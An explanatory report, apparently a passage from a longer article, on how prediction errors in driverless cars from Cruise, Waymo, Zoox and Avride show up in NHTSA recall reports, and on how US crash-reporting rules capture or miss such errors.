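An average over all vehicles can hide such a difference between vehicle types. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of car drivers and 10% of bus drivers refuse to make room, and that one vehicle in 50 is a bus, so that about 1.2% of all drivers refuse. If a collision is 50 times as bad as waiting, pulling out is worthwhile whenever the chance of a refusal is below 2%. Software that uses the average will therefore pull out in front of every vehicle, including the buses, which it would wait for if it took vehicle type into account.

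Google said it had tested thousands of variations of the crash in its simulator. Because engineers decide how the simulated bus drivers behave, such tests can show that the new software waits when a bus keeps going, but not how often real bus drivers yield.

### Wrong predictions that weren't about intent

Two other recall reports identify prediction as the problem, although neither describes a clear case of misjudged intent. On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) that its software had detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one, and the bus began to slow. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and pull the rear along, so the car braked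 too late.

Cruise attributed the collision to prediction, but the problem began when the front section of the bus was hidden from the sensors. The software gave more weight to what it expected from the hidden front than to the visible rear section, which was slowing down. In the 2026 tests by Kılınç and colleagues, repeating the last known measurements worked well for vehicles that were briefly out of view. The bus crash shows that such assumptions can fail when the hidden vehicle changes its behavior. Cruise had introduced the faulty feature on January 12, ten weeks before the crash, and released a fix two days after the crash.

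In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup, and a second one hit it several minutes later. Both impacts were at low relative speed and injured nobody. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo said that its software may have incorrectly predicted the motion of vehicles towed in this way.

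The second collision matters when estimating how rare such errors are, because two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, while two human drivers might well have judged the odd-looking pickup differently. An error that is rare across a fleet can therefore happen almost every time a particular situation occurs.

Waymo attributes its more recent recalls to other causes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company said its cars could start moving again while a school bus was still showing its flashing lights or stop arm, because the software could conclude that the car was in the bus's way and should move on. This involves a judgment about the bus, but Waymo doesn't describe it as a wrong prediction of what the bus driver would do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that could slow down for flooded lanes without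 stopping, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones.

### Avride's own lane changes

Avride's recall of August 2026 differs from Zoox's because it concerned the software's confidence in its own maneuvers rather than in a prediction about someone else. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company said that its software could carry out "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". The software could veer, merge or steer abruptly into the next lane without yielding to a vehicle there or leaving enough room. Avride doesn't say that its software misread another driver. The 223 recalled vehicles always had an operator on board, but the maneuvers could come with too little warning for the operator to step in.

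Several errors could have caused the sideswipe. The software might not have detected the other vehicle, might have detected it but wrongly expected it to slow down, or might have predicted its motion correctly but left too small a margin. Only the second would be an intent error. Perception was probably not the main problem, because the new software blocks a lane change when it identifies a potential conflict, which wouldn't help with a vehicle it hadn't detected. But we can't tell from this fix whether the original software made a wrong prediction or a bad plan.

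NHTSA opened its investigation on May 6, citing 21 incidents that Avride had reported between December 2025 and April 2026. Avride had already released the main fixes between January and March and finished installing them on April 27. It didn't decide that the earlier software warranted a recall report until August, after reviewing the incidents in response to NHTSA's questions. If a company corrects a prediction error in a routine update and never concludes that it was a safety defect, the error won't appear in the recall records.

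### How far to trust a recall report

NHTSA's public recall summaries are not independent findings. In a letter about the towed-pickup recall, NHTSA (2024) restated Waymo's description of the problem and asked Waymo to check it against the company's records. Companies have reasons to be accurate, because NHTSA can investigate and penalize them, but they also have an interest in describing a crash as rare and the problem as already fixed by an update. Cruise described both of its collisions this way.

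The school-bus recall is a reason to be careful with claims about fixes. NHTSA is examining whether Waymo's update worked, because Waymo's robotaxis continued to pass stopped school buses (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). Most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully installed the fix (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). The recall doesn't show that the Cruise and Zoox fixes failed, but Cruise published no test results that others could check when it reported that its new software would have avoided the collision.

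None of the companies has published the probabilities its software assigned to each possible maneuver in the seconds before a crash. Even a short record would help outsiders judge whether errors in prediction or in planning contributed more.

### What US rules require

The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025. They apply to a list of named companies, and only if the automated system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. For automated vehicles, the deadlines are:

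| Deadline | Crashes covered |
|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Someone dies or goes to a hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with property damage that probably exceeds $1,000 |
| The 15th of the following month | Crashes with less damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

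Companies must file similar five-day reports, but no monthly ones, for driver-assistance systems that need constant human supervision. A company that fails to report promptly, fully and truthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

These thresholds make some kinds of intent error more likely to be reported than others. If a robotaxi misjudges a car and hits it, the company must report the crash even if the damage is slight. But if the robotaxi stops for a false alarm and the car behind hits it, the company doesn't have to report the crash when the damage is under $1,000 and none of the five-day conditions applies. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that it wanted to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated one. This reduces paperwork but also removes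 some of the evidence about needless braking.

NHTSA declined to require companies to report near misses because of the extra work involved. This is a serious gap for counting intent errors, since most misjudgments probably end in hard braking or a swerve rather than contact. NHTSA's crash reporting order also doesn't require companies to report what their software predicted, so a wrong prediction shows up only if the company mentions it in the free-text narrative. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of that narrative confidential.

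NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year for automated vehicles. It rejected calls to have them independently verified, arguing that this would delay reports meant as an early warning and that it can demand more data when it investigates. This approach is reasonable for finding defects, and Avride's recall shows that it can work. The reports are less useful for comparing companies, because they don't include total mileage and NHTSA says it didn't design them for that. Companies have also sometimes reported driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, according to NHTSA's crash-data page.

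The order expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it, but the agency plans to make it a permanent regulation. The US government is also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rulemaking that would seek comment on how to assess automated driving, with the aim of eventually developing objective, repeatable tests.

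The Zoox crash would make a good test of this kind. A car could creep out of a driveway toward the automated vehicle's lane at several approach speeds, stopping in some runs and pulling out in others. The test needs both outcomes because an automated vehicle that always predicted the car would stop would crash only in the runs where it pulled out.
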